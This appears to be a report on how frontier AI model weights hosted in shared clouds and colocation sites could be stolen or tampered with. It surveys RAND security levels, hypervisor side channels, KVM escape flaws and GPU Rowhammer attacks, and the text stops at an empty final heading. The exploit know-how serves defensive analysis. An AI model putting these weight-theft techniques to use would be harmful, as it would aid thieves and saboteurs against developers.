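# Multi-tenant cloud and colocation facilities as an attack surface for frontier AI models

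## Where frontier models run and what has to be protected

A frontier AI model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Only a few companies build such models, and some of the leading ones, including Anthropic and OpenAI, own few of the machines they use. They rent chips from cloud providers, which often rent the buildings that house them. A tenant is a customer who rents computing or floor space from a provider that also serves others. Being a tenant puts a company's model within closer reach of other tenants, the provider's staff, and anyone who breaks into the provider's systems.

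The most valuable thing on those machines is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. A developer produces them in a training run, in which thousands of chips process a vast body of data for weeks or months, adjusting the weights a little at each step. Hardware fails often at that scale, so the run regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and training state from which it can resume. Checkpoints are larger than the finished model because common training methods keep a high-precision copy of every weight plus two running averages. Together these take about 12 bytes per weight, while the finished model needs two or fewer. A long run therefore produces many very large files, and a thief would need only one from late in the run.

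### Theft and tampering

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without its developer. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, gives this as its reason for worrying more about weights than about code or training data. The weights are the end product of all the expensive inputs, and RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but still needs the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief may be able to infer it from them. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

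A stolen copy also escapes the developer's safeguards. The stronger protections in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include classifiers that screen requests in real time for help with chemical and biological weapons, manual vetting of users who get exemptions, and controls against theft of the weights. The first two work only while people use the model through a service that applies them, so they depend on the controls against theft. A developer also cannot recall a copy once it is out. RAND knows of at least one leading model that leaked permanently, and of a second leak that may also qualify.

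Tampering is the other harm. An attacker with write access to a training run could alter the data, code or weights so that the finished model misbehaves under conditions the attacker chooses, or could simply ruin months of work. RAND's analysis covers theft, copying and mimicry of weights, and it names the integrity of models as important but out of scope. RAND didn't design its recommendations to prevent tampering, but a developer that met them in full would close many of the routes a saboteur might take, since both harms start with unauthorised access.

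### Forms of hosting

In a multi-tenant cloud, several customers share hardware or the provider's software and are kept apart mainly by software. In colocation, a company rents space, power and cooling for its own equipment in a building that other companies also use. Other arrangements are more shared than both, less shared than both, or somewhere in between. The table lists the arrangements from most to least shared, and each row describes the usual case because contracts vary.

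| Form of hosting | Hardware | Software | Network | Doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared virtual machines | Provider's; several tenants on one server | Provider runs the hypervisor, tenant runs its own operating system and programs | Provider's; tenant configures a virtual slice | Provider |
| Managed model service | Provider's | Provider runs much or all of the serving software; developer supplies the weights | Provider's | Provider |
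| Dedicated servers | Provider's; one tenant per server | Tenant from the operating system up, provider below it | Provider's, with other tenants on it | Provider |
| Whole leased cluster | Provider's; one tenant throughout | Tenant runs the jobs; provider often runs the layer that manages the machines | One tenant inside the cluster; provider runs it and its outside links | Provider or its landlord |
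| Colocation cage | Developer's | Developer | Developer's inside the cage; building operator and carriers outside | Operator guards the building, developer controls the cage |
| Developer-owned building | Developer's | Developer | Developer's, up to the carriers' lines | Developer, often through contractors |

The hypervisor in the first row is the software that divides one physical server into separate virtual machines. It is the main barrier between unrelated customers who share a processor and memory. Even when it works as designed, information can leak through side channels, which are unintended physical or timing effects of computation. A frontier model fills whole servers, so its developer has little reason to run it on part of one. But the smaller machines that build the model's software, schedule its jobs or store its passwords may well be ordinary virtual machines.

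With a managed model service, the cloud provider offers the model to its own customers. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, is sold this way through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry, and Anthropic said in April 2026 that more than 100,000 customers were running it on Bedrock. Customers send requests and get answers but have no access to the servers. Where the provider runs the serving software, however, that software handles the weights directly, so a flaw in it weakens the model's protection even if the developer never sees the code.

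A tenant that rents dedicated servers doesn't share a processor with other tenants, but the provider can still administer those servers below the operating system. Every large operator does this through a separate management network and controllers built into the servers, which the tenant does not control. The provider also runs a control plane, the software and identity systems that create, configure and grant access to tenants' resources. An intruder with enough authority in the control plane can gain access through the provider's own software without defeating a hypervisor.

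A developer that leases a whole cluster also has its internal network to itself, but it still shares the control plane, the storage, the external network links and the people who repair the machines. In colocation, the developer owns the equipment and runs all its software, but other companies' racks may stand a few metres away, and cross-connects (direct cables between two companies' equipment inside a data centre) run through shared parts of the building.

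Further down the table, neighbours disappear well before provider insiders do. Provider insiders are the employees and contractors of the cloud, colocation or hardware operator, not the AI developer's own staff. They are present in every row except the last, and even there the developer needs builders, electricians and chip suppliers.

### Who hosts whom in 2026

Anthropic rents from several large hosts at once. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is its primary provider for training, and as of April 2026 Anthropic was using more than one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. Amazon also built a cluster, Project Rainier, to host Anthropic's internal workloads, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon to invest up to $25B in Anthropic* (2026). In May, Anthropic made a deal for all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Its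 announcement, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, also lists agreements for up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, 5 gigawatts from Google and the chip designer Broadcom starting in 2027, $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and a $50 billion programme with the data-centre company Fluidstack. By October, the SpaceX deals had grown to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), which cites the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing.

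Much of this capacity does not exist yet, and Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* rightly distinguishes capacity that a developer has under contract from capacity that has power and permits. Anthropic will own very little of it. The company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

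Anthropic is making some movement away from the big clouds, but accounts differ on who will manage its new data centres. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) described the Fluidstack sites, in Texas, New York and elsewhere, as the first major build-out Anthropic had taken on directly. In June 2026 a wire story on the website of 93.5 The Lloyd relayed a report by The Information that Anthropic planned to lease and manage its own data centres, with preliminary agreements for more than a gigawatt. The prospectus calls the strategy Anthropic Direct. As Forlini summarises it, outside partners will obtain the land, power and buildings and continue to manage the data centres, and Anthropic will lease computing from them. The prospectus is the later and more authoritative account. If it is right, Anthropic Direct reduces the company's dependence on rival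 AI developers but leaves much of the physical control with the outside partners. The money also comes largely from others. The Next Web's *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres* covers a platform from the investment firms Macquarie and GIC that will build sites for the company.

OpenAI's position is similar. It trained GPT-5.5 at its flagship site in Abilene, Texas, which runs on Oracle's cloud, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI uses there but does not operate the buildings, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres using satellite images and public filings. At least three companies are therefore involved in the site where OpenAI trained what was then its most capable model. Epoch AI estimates that all eight buildings were running by November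 2026, with computing power equal to about a million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

OpenAI's newer deals follow the same pattern. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio that SB Energy will own and operate, with the first 800 megawatts due in 2028. OpenAI expects the project to create 2,500 long-term maintenance jobs. Most of those workers may never touch a server, but the figure suggests how many people could enter the site. TensorWave, a smaller cloud company, will supply another 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026).

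SpaceX also develops models, and it owns its machines. According to its May securities filing, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), the company is training its Grok 5 model at a second site, Colossus II. But according to the same passage, Anthropic has access to capacity across both Colossus and Colossus II for $1.25 billion a month, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic is therefore the tenant of a competing frontier developer, and the separation between them at Colossus II protects both companies' models. If either ends the contract, Anthropic has about three months to move its work and clear its data off SpaceX's hardware.

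Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and competitors. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "gain insight" into its business and computing needs. The warning is about commercial knowledge and doesn't suggest that a cloud provider has looked at or would look at a tenant's weights. It does show that Anthropic regards its hosts as having their own interests.

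### Training in a few places, inference in many

Large training runs usually take place on dedicated clusters, such as Abilene, because the chips must constantly exchange results over a very fast internal network. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, does not have this constraint. A developer can spread it across many sites to respond faster, comply with local rules on where data may be kept, and use whatever capacity is free. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon extends inference to Asia and Europe, and Anthropic said that Colossus 1 would directly improve capacity for paying Claude subscribers.

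Each group of chips that serves a model holds a full copy of its weights in memory. If a developer used groups of 64 chips, a figure chosen only for illustration, a site with 220,000 chips would hold about 3,400 copies, and an attacker would need only one. Inference therefore increases the number of places from which a thief could take the finished model. A saboteur could do the most damage where the model is trained, because the weights and their checkpoints are gathered there.

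This division is not strict. Anthropic uses the same pool of Trainium chips for both kinds of work. It has also built software that moves workloads between the chips of different clouds, which is presumably useful only if weights are ready at more than one provider. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving Claude's users, and most went to research and development. Besides final training runs, this work includes experiments on trained models, some of them unreleased, and those experiments also need copies of the weights.

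### Attackers and security levels

The protection a system needs depends on who is attacking it. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5, for systems that hold model weights.

| Class | Operations it includes | Matching level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; experienced hackers' wholly untargeted attacks | SL1: likely stops amateurs |
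| OC2 | Professional hackers working alone; capable groups on low-priority targets | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professionals |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely stops crime syndicates and insiders |
| OC4 | Standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can run over 100 a year | SL4: likely stops most of these |
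| OC5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states, rare even for them | SL5: plausibly stops these |

The levels are cumulative. RAND lists measures for each one, which it regards as a minimum and a starting point rather than a formal standard. The levels are meant to fit the voluntary policies in which developers name the attackers they intend to withstand.

Several of the measures apply directly to rented hardware. At SL1, the only physical security measure is to use cloud providers' data centres, and RAND says that organisations gain considerable protection just by using modern clouds. SL2 adds guards and a visitor log, but its threat model leaves out insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 includes insiders and calls for dedicated devices for the weights, sweeps of the premises for intruders and hidden devices, narrow software interfaces that make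 copying hard, and security checks on suppliers, including those that provide air conditioning.

The assumed attacker at SL4 is a state. This level adds isolated storage for weights, a ban on personal devices near that storage, and hardware-enforced limits on output. The output limits are a form of egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave a protected environment in a given time. SL4 also calls for confidential computing where available, which uses hardware to keep data encrypted in memory and unreadable even to the machine's operator. A tenant can check that this protection is in place through attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which firmware and software it is running.

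RAND addressed these measures to AI organisations, but a tenant cannot carry out many of them. It does not hire the guards at Abilene, and it cannot sweep its landlord's building unless the contract allows it. From SL2 upwards, a developer on rented hardware depends on its host for some of the measures its security level requires.

The scale rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists, listed 38 ways of attacking weights, and had the specialists rate how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. They largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker classes of attacker, and broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk. They disagreed about what the strongest states can do, and side channels were among the most disputed items on the list. RAND thinks its ratings for the most capable attackers may be too low, because many of the national security experts it consulted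 said that most of the operations they knew of at that level had never become public.

### What size protects

Frontier models are large, with weights that run to terabytes, and RAND counts this as an advantage for the defender, because large transfers are easier to notice or block. The effect is easy to calculate. If the weights take up *S* bytes and the attacker can extract *r* bytes per second, the theft takes

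*t* = *S* / *r*

seconds. Take an illustrative model of 2 terabytes, or 2 × 10¹² bytes, which is a trillion weights at two bytes each:

- At 32 bytes per second, a slow side channel, the theft takes 6.25 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 2,000 years.
- At 1 megabyte per second, a modest internet connection, it takes 2 million seconds, or 23 days.
- At 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary link in a data centre, it takes 1,600 seconds, or 27 minutes.

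An attacker can shorten these times, but not enough to make the slowest case practical. Storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen cuts the model to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality. This reduces 27 minutes to less than seven, and 2,000 years to 500. Running a thousand slow leaks at once, each reading a different part of the uncompressed weights without error, would still take two years, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

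A model's size does not protect it from tampering, because a change to a few lines of training code may take a few hundred bytes, which the attacker has to send in only once.

The large size of the weights does not protect the keys and passwords that guard them. A typical strong encryption key is 32 bytes long, so the side channel that would need two thousand years to leak the model can leak the key in one second. Finding the key can be harder, because searching a terabyte of memory at 32 bytes per second would take about a thousand years. The attacker also needs something the key opens, such as an encrypted copy of the weights that they can already reach, or an account with permission to download them. They can then copy the weights at network speed. A leak of a few bytes per second is therefore dangerous mainly when it exposes a key or password that opens a faster path to the weights.

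## Leaks between tenants on a shared processor

A small virtual machine needs only a fraction of a server, so a cloud provider runs several on one processor, often for unrelated customers. The hypervisor keeps them apart mainly by controlling memory. When a program uses a memory address, the processor looks it up in a table that the hypervisor controls. Each virtual machine has its own table, which covers only the memory assigned to it, so a tenant has no address for a neighbour's data. Amazon and Google both base their hypervisors on KVM, which is part of Linux.

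The tables prevent direct reading, but a tenant may still notice traces that a neighbour's work leaves in shared hardware. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* illustrates the general problem using a program that checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. A guess with the right first character takes slightly longer to fail, so someone who times many guesses can work out the password character by character, even though the program never outputs it.

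Caches leak similar information. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Each core (one of the processor's independent computing units) normally has small caches of its own, and many cores share a larger one, the last-level cache. When one tenant's data push another's out of a shared cache, the second tenant takes longer to read those data again. By timing these reads, the second tenant can learn roughly which part of the cache the first tenant used, and when. That can be enough to expose a secret key if the first tenant's encryption program uses different memory for different key bits.

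Speculative execution can expose the data itself. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions come next and starts executing them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the data it fetched may stay in the cache. An attacker who can influence the predictions may get the processor to fetch data the attacker isn't allowed to read, and then infer that data from cache timings.

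### The fixes of 2018

Researchers disclosed Spectre, the best-known family of speculative-execution flaws, on 3 January 2018. Intel learned of a related flaw, L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), the same day, according to VUSec, the systems security group at VU Amsterdam. On affected Intel chips, L1TF let a virtual machine read any data in its core's innermost cache, no matter whose it was.

Intel corrected the design in later chips. On older ones, stopping the leak completely required switching off the hardware support for the hypervisor's memory tables, which would have slowed every virtual machine badly. Cloud providers chose measures that slowed the machines less. They cleared the innermost cache at certain moments before a virtual machine ran and stopped different customers from using one core at the same time. By 16 August 2018 Amazon had updated all the servers behind EC2, its virtual machine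 service, according to AWS's *L1 Terminal Fault Speculative Execution Issue* (2018).

These measures blocked the known attacks without removing the cause. Many engineers thought that was enough, because a real cloud is hard to attack. The attacker has to get onto the same server as the victim, other tenants' work disturbs the timings, and the leaks are slow. İnci and colleagues attacked the last-level cache on EC2 in 2015, but their method relied on features that modern clouds no longer offer. In a design paper, Amazon ruled out such attacks as impractical. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues tested that judgement in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (2024).

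### Keys taken in minutes or hours

Zhao and colleagues targeted Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs in short-lived containers. A container may stay on one server for only a few minutes, so the attacker has to be quick. Existing methods took 10 to 24 times as long on Cloud Run as on a quiet laboratory machine. In the hardest case, the preparation alone would have taken at least 14.6 hours, which Zhao and colleagues cut to 2.4 minutes.

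The victim was a program that signs messages with ECDSA, a common digital signature method, in a version with a known weakness. Each ECDSA signature uses a fresh secret number, and anyone who learns enough about those numbers can calculate the signing key. The researchers recovered a median of 81% of the bits of the secret number, in 19 seconds on average. That time doesn't include getting onto the victim's server, which the team had dealt with in earlier work, also on Cloud Run. A later article, *From Colocation to Exfiltration* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), describes this as the first demonstration of a leak between tenants on the public Cloud Run service.

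A tenant can do a lot to prevent this particular leak by using encryption software whose timing and memory use do not depend on the secret. Amazon's open-source library s2n-tls protects against timing leaks this way, and a mathematical proof backs that protection. But the attack techniques should work on any modern Intel server with the same type of cache, and the researchers think Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds may be susceptible too.

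The L1TF Reloaded attack works even when the victim's code is well written. In *Rain*, a paper for the 2026 IEEE security symposium, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues combined L1TF with a minor KVM flaw of a kind engineers had considered harmless on its own. On Google's cloud, this let them read any part of another virtual machine's memory. They rented machines through ordinary customer accounts and had no inside information about the cloud providers' hypervisors.

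For safety, the researchers ran both the attacker and victim virtual machines on dedicated hosts that held no one else's, with permission from Amazon and Google. Both companies confirmed that their shared hosts use the same hardware and software, which limits how much this weakens the result. However, the experiment didn't test whether an attacker could get onto a chosen victim's server.

The Google victim was a standard web server, and the attack targeted the private key that proves the website's identity. It recovered the whole key in 25 of 28 runs on mostly idle hosts, taking 14.2 hours on average. An early preparation stage accounted for three quarters of that average and could take half an hour or three days. Extracting the key took about 25 minutes. The researchers then added virtual machines that kept the memory, disks and network as busy as possible. All ten runs succeeded, in an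 average of 15.2 hours, so this kind of noise gave the victim almost no protection.

On Amazon's cloud, the same attack could read the hypervisor's own memory at the same speed, about one byte per second, with fewer errors. The researchers learned from that memory that two victim machines were on the server, but they got no data from inside either one.

VMScape, an attack from ETH Zurich, is much faster. It targets QEMU, a program that often runs alongside KVM and imitates devices such as disks for the virtual machine. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reports that the attack reads QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second on AMD's Zen 4 chips, and that the researchers found and extracted a disk encryption key within 1,092 seconds (about 18 minutes). At that rate they could have read at most 35,000 bytes, so they evidently worked out where the key was instead of searching all of memory.

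The key leaked in the VMScape attack came from the hypervisor's side, not from a neighbouring virtual machine. The demonstration used KVM and QEMU in their default configuration, so how well the attack would work against a particular cloud depends on whether the provider uses QEMU or its own replacement. All AMD Zen processors and older Intel ones are affected. The researchers told the manufacturers in June 2025, and Linux developers released a fix that clears the processor's record of past guesses before QEMU takes over from a virtual machine. Intel says in *VMSCAPE* (2025) that existing protections on its chips can deal with the problem, and tells customers to install the Linux updates.

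### Why Amazon's tenants were safer

The results on Google and Amazon differ because their hypervisors can reach different amounts of tenant data. In an ordinary Linux system, the kernel keeps almost all of the machine's memory within reach because this is convenient and fast. If an attacker can make a hypervisor built on this kernel fetch data speculatively, it can fetch any tenant's data. Amazon removes tenants' memory from the hypervisor's reach, so the same attack exposes much less on its servers.

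Amazon had already claimed that this design gave Nitro, the custom hardware and software under EC2, "natural immunity" to L1TF. After the disclosure, Saidi wrote in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that the data of customers on Nitro were not at risk. The experiment supports him, but Amazon didn't tell the researchers exactly what it removes, and they didn't check every other place where tenant data might briefly sit, such as input and output buffers. They also argue that seeing the hypervisor's own memory would help an attacker who has a second flaw to exploit.

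Google accepted that the attack was a direct threat to its customers. It paid the researchers more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud programme had ever given. Both companies installed the researchers' patch for the flaw in KVM. Google also introduced address space isolation on its vulnerable processors, a technique in which the hypervisor normally works without access to sensitive data and switches to full access only when it has to. Weisse, Shahid and colleagues explain in *Address Space Isolation* that Google's engineers wanted it because the other defences were either slow or incomplete.

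The patch alone would be a weak defence. Google searched KVM for flaws of this type in 2020 and removed the ones it found, but the researchers later found another they could exploit. The code pattern is so common that nobody can be confident of removing every case. Keeping tenant data out of reach doesn't require finding every case, but someone still has to correctly identify the sensitive data.

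The older chips will be in service for some time. By the researchers' count, 4 of Amazon's 10 general-purpose machine types with Intel processors might run on chips affected by L1TF, as might 4 of Google's 20 Intel types. These are counts of machine types on offer, and nobody outside the companies knows how many servers are used for each type. The researchers also warn that other cloud providers could be at risk. This matters for AI developers that rent from smaller companies, which may not have a custom hypervisor or a large team to maintain one.

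The attacks went on for several months without Amazon or Google noticing, although both companies knew which machines the researchers were using. Google had been monitoring for certain kinds of L1TF attack since 2018. The absence of known thefts by this method is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

The researchers did not blame the two providers. They told CyberScoop readers and the audience at a Dutch hacker conference in August 2025 that ordinary users have little to fear from such flaws, because an attacker must first run a program on the victim's processor. Public clouds, however, let anyone with an account run programs on processors shared with other customers.

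### Faster leaks through software flaws

Processor flaws have kept appearing in 2026. In May, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* listed a fault in AMD's Zen 2 chips that could have allowed unauthorised access to data. In June, they listed another in some Arm designs that let less privileged software write to protected memory. Google says it deployed fixes for the AMD fault across its infrastructure.

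The ordinary programming errors reported in KVM in 2026 were more serious for tenants than side channels. These errors break the memory tables themselves, so an attacker can read memory at close to normal speed.

In November, researchers at the security firm Terra Security used one such error to reach about 127 gigabytes of a server's memory from a virtual machine they had rented from the cloud company DigitalOcean, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026). L1TF Reloaded would need about 4,000 years to read that much. On their own server, the researchers could also change the hypervisor's memory, so the flaw may allow tampering as well as theft.

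The flaw affects only AMD servers whose owner has turned on nested virtualisation, which lets a tenant run virtual machines inside a virtual machine. Many of the cloud providers the researchers surveyed had not turned it on for AMD machines. DigitalOcean patched its servers without interrupting customers. Nobody has reported any criminal use, but there is also no guidance on how to detect a past attack. A security fix in 2022 introduced the error, which went unnoticed for almost four years.

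It was at least the fifth such flaw in five months:

- In July Google patched Januscape, which could let a tenant break out of a virtual machine and compromise the server. The error had been in Linux since 2010, as Baba Aissa (2026), in *Elle dormait depuis 16 ans dans le cœur de la virtualisation Linux*, reports.
- In August Google patched a second KVM flaw that could allow an escape, this time on both Intel and AMD servers.
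- In September came a flaw on Arm processors that gave tenants both read and write access to the server's memory where nested virtualisation was on, according to The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026).
- In October researchers used a flaw called PwnEscape to read server memory in the live service of Vercel, a web-hosting company. They took control of a server only in laboratory tests, as The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports.

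Google had seen no sign of attackers using either of the flaws it patched, and its customers did not have to do anything. Organisations that run their own hypervisors had to install the updates themselves, including any developer that runs KVM on its own equipment in a colocation cage.

Amazon is trying to rule out this type of error by mathematical proof. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component that controls all access to tenants' memory and that the rest of the hypervisor cannot bypass. It is available only on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processors. Amazon has proved that the verified parts keep each virtual machine's data private and unaltered during the basic operations of starting, running and shutting down. The proofs assume that the hardware works correctly, so they would not have ruled out L1TF, which was a hardware flaw.

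### What a tenant can buy

A developer can avoid most of these leaks by not sharing the processor. Amazon never lets two customers use a core at the same time, and on most of its machine types a core belongs to one customer for as long as that customer's virtual machine stays on the server. On its cheapest machine types, customers may use the same core in turn, and the hypervisor clears the leftover state between them. That protects the small caches inside each core.

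The last-level cache, which Zhao and colleagues exploited on Google's service, is harder to divide. Some of Amazon's smaller virtual machines share parts of it, though AWS says they don't use those parts at the same time. On a typical server with two Intel processors, a virtual machine half the size of the largest type has a whole processor to itself, including its last-level cache.

A customer can pay more to reserve the entire server. Amazon sells this as Dedicated Instances and Dedicated Hosts, and Google's equivalent is sole-tenant machines, which L1TF Reloaded used. Reserving a server removes the hostile neighbour that every attack described so far needs. It doesn't fix flaws in the hypervisor, so untrusted code that the customer runs in one virtual machine could still attack the others.

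### Where frontier developers are exposed

Training clusters and most servers that answer users' requests already have this protection, because a frontier model fills whole machines. Even without it, these side channels would be too slow to extract the model's weights.

Supporting services on ordinary virtual machines are a more realistic target, because some hold credentials that can start jobs on the training cluster or download files from its storage. The web server key that L1TF Reloaded stole was about 256 bytes of secret data, and many credentials are shorter. No public account describes an attacker reaching a frontier model this way, and outsiders cannot see which of a developer's services run on shared machines. The risk is an inference from what the attacks can read and what such services usually store.

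The provider's own credentials may be exposed too. Weisse and colleagues list them, along with customer data, among the things a speculative attack can steal from a server. VMScape took its key from the provider's side of the barrier. If a shared server holds a credential that works elsewhere in the provider's systems, leaking it could affect even tenants who use only dedicated hardware. How much an attacker could reach would depend on how narrowly the provider limits each credential.

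Finding the right server is probably the main obstacle for an attacker targeting a particular developer, because the provider decides where each virtual machine goes and a large cloud has a vast number of servers. Zhao and colleagues showed that an attacker can get onto a chosen victim's server on Cloud Run, where the provider constantly starts new containers. A long-lived virtual machine in a large region may be much harder to find. But a patient attacker can settle for any of the many machines that hold something useful.

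Credentials that expire quickly help against the slower attacks. A password that lasts an hour will usually expire before a 14-hour attack finishes. But most of the 14 hours went on preparation, and an attacker who has already found the victim's virtual machine could probably extract a fresh credential in under an hour. VMScape took 18 minutes from start to finish, and an attack using the KVM flaw on DigitalOcean's servers would have been too quick for expiry to help.

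These attacks also don't require a state's resources. University groups carried out all three side-channel attacks, and the L1TF Reloaded team used rented machines and had no help from insiders. RAND's specialists disagreed in 2024 about how feasible side channels were, before L1TF Reloaded and VMScape were published. Both results support the specialists who took the threat seriously, at least for stealing keys.

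A developer can also put hostile code on its own servers. AI companies run code written by their users or models, often in virtual machines meant to contain it. PwnEscape worked against a commercial service of this type. If a developer runs such code on a server that also holds its own credentials, reserving the server from the cloud provider does not protect them, because the untrusted code is already running there. The remedy is to run untrusted code on separate servers that hold no valuable credentials.

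## Shared accelerators, cluster networks and rented servers

Frontier models run mostly on accelerators, chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) made by Nvidia. An accelerator has its own memory, separate from the server's, and the weights must be there while the model runs. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on protecting models from theft, explains that the software serving a model usually loads the weights once, at startup, and keeps them in this memory until the service stops. For speed, the weights are stored unencrypted, in large continuous blocks and in a predictable order. Anyone who got a raw copy of the memory could work out the model's structure from the data alone.

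An attacker who can read accelerator memory therefore doesn't need to find a key first, unlike an attacker who relies on a slow processor leak. Accelerators also add more privileged software to attack. Programs use an accelerator through its driver, a large body of code that runs with the operating system's privileges, and a mistake in the driver or the tools around it can give a tenant control of the whole server.

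A common network link for a single accelerator carries 400 gigabits per second. It would move the illustrative 2-terabyte model in 40 seconds, so the size of the weights gives them very little protection inside a cluster.

Cloud customers may take turns on one accelerator, each get a fixed portion of it, or each get whole accelerators in a server they share with other customers. Frontier developers avoid most of this sharing for their largest models, but perhaps not for smaller models and experiments.

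### Memory left over from another user

When an accelerator passes from one program to another, the first program's data should be erased. In January 2024 the security firm Trail of Bits reported in *LeftoverLocals* that many GPUs did not clear their local memory, a small, fast working area on the chip. A program could therefore read values that an earlier program had left there. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, warned that this was possible even when the two programs belonged to different users.

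The researchers ran a language model with 7 billion weights on a desktop AMD graphics card while a second program on the same card collected leaked data. Each leak yielded about 5.5 megabytes. The leaks from one query totaled about 181 megabytes, enough for the researchers to reconstruct the model's answer with high precision, but they did not recover the model itself.

This was a laboratory test on a consumer card, but the flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, including some of AMD's data-centre products. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024), an entry in a Spanish government database, lists the MI300X and MI300A accelerators as affected and rates the flaw 6.5 out of 10, or medium. AMD planned a new operating mode to prevent the leak. Six months after the disclosure, Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024) still marked every listed release of that Linux system as vulnerable and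 the fix as deferred.

### Flipped bits

Accelerator memory can also corrupt the data it holds. It stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. Repeatedly reading one row can drain charge from the rows beside it and flip some of their bits. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to access. Researchers have used it against ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

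In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first such flips on an Nvidia GPU, the A6000 workstation card. They found only eight, but that was enough to cut an AI model's accuracy from 80% to under 1% (The Hacker News, 2025). One bit can matter this much because, in a common 16-bit format for storing weights, flipping the highest exponent bit of a small number makes it 65,536 times larger. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, and the error spreads through the calculations that follow.

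Nvidia told customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores a few extra bits with each block of data. ECC can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. It takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow the GPU by up to 10%.

By 2026 several teams had found a more serious use for flipped bits: corrupting the tables that control which memory a GPU program may use, and from there taking over the server. TechSpot reports that researchers at UNC Chapel Hill and Georgia Tech got kernel-level control of Linux machines with two generations of Nvidia GPUs. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *GPUThor* that ECC still blocked these attacks, and that they then defeated ECC.

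The researchers' attack caused roughly 100 to 500 times as many bit flips per gigabyte, depending on the card, as the strongest earlier attack on a GPU. Across four models of workstation card, they found 387 places where two bits in a block flipped together and two where three did. ECC detects a double flip but can't correct it, and the GPU needs a reset. With a triple flip, ECC may change the data to another wrong value without warning. On an A6000 with ECC on, the researchers caused about one crash an hour. They also took control of the host computer. Finding usable errors took about four days, and gaining access to memory then took less than two minutes.

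The GPUThor paper demonstrates a takeover with error correction (ECC) on for only one GPU model, the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes this for all four. The other three cards were rented from a cloud provider that doesn't let its customers turn ECC on, so those customers couldn't have followed Nvidia's advice to use it against Rowhammer.

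None of this has yet worked on the accelerators that hold frontier models, which generally use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in stacks beside the chip. *GPUHammer* found no flips on a rented A100, a data-centre accelerator with HBM, and Lin and colleagues found none on the HBM cards they tested. They point out that the A100 and its successors still rely on the same class of ECC, so a triple flip could get past it.

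I would not read too much into the negative results, since the attack was designed around one generation of workstation memory.

 GPU attacks went from about 16 flips per gigabyte to as many as 377,000 in little more than a year.

No software update can fully repair the flaw, because it lies in the memory chips. OSG (2026), a network that pools computing power for researchers, passed on Nvidia's August advice to combine ECC with an IOMMU, a hardware gate that limits which parts of the server's main memory a device can reach. Nvidia also advised operators to watch for memory errors and to use data-centre products where security matters more. Watching for errors helps only partly, because silent triple flips don't register, and Lin and colleagues found that the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand. According to The Next Web, they advise against sharing a GPU between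 customers who don't trust each other.

### Containers that don't contain

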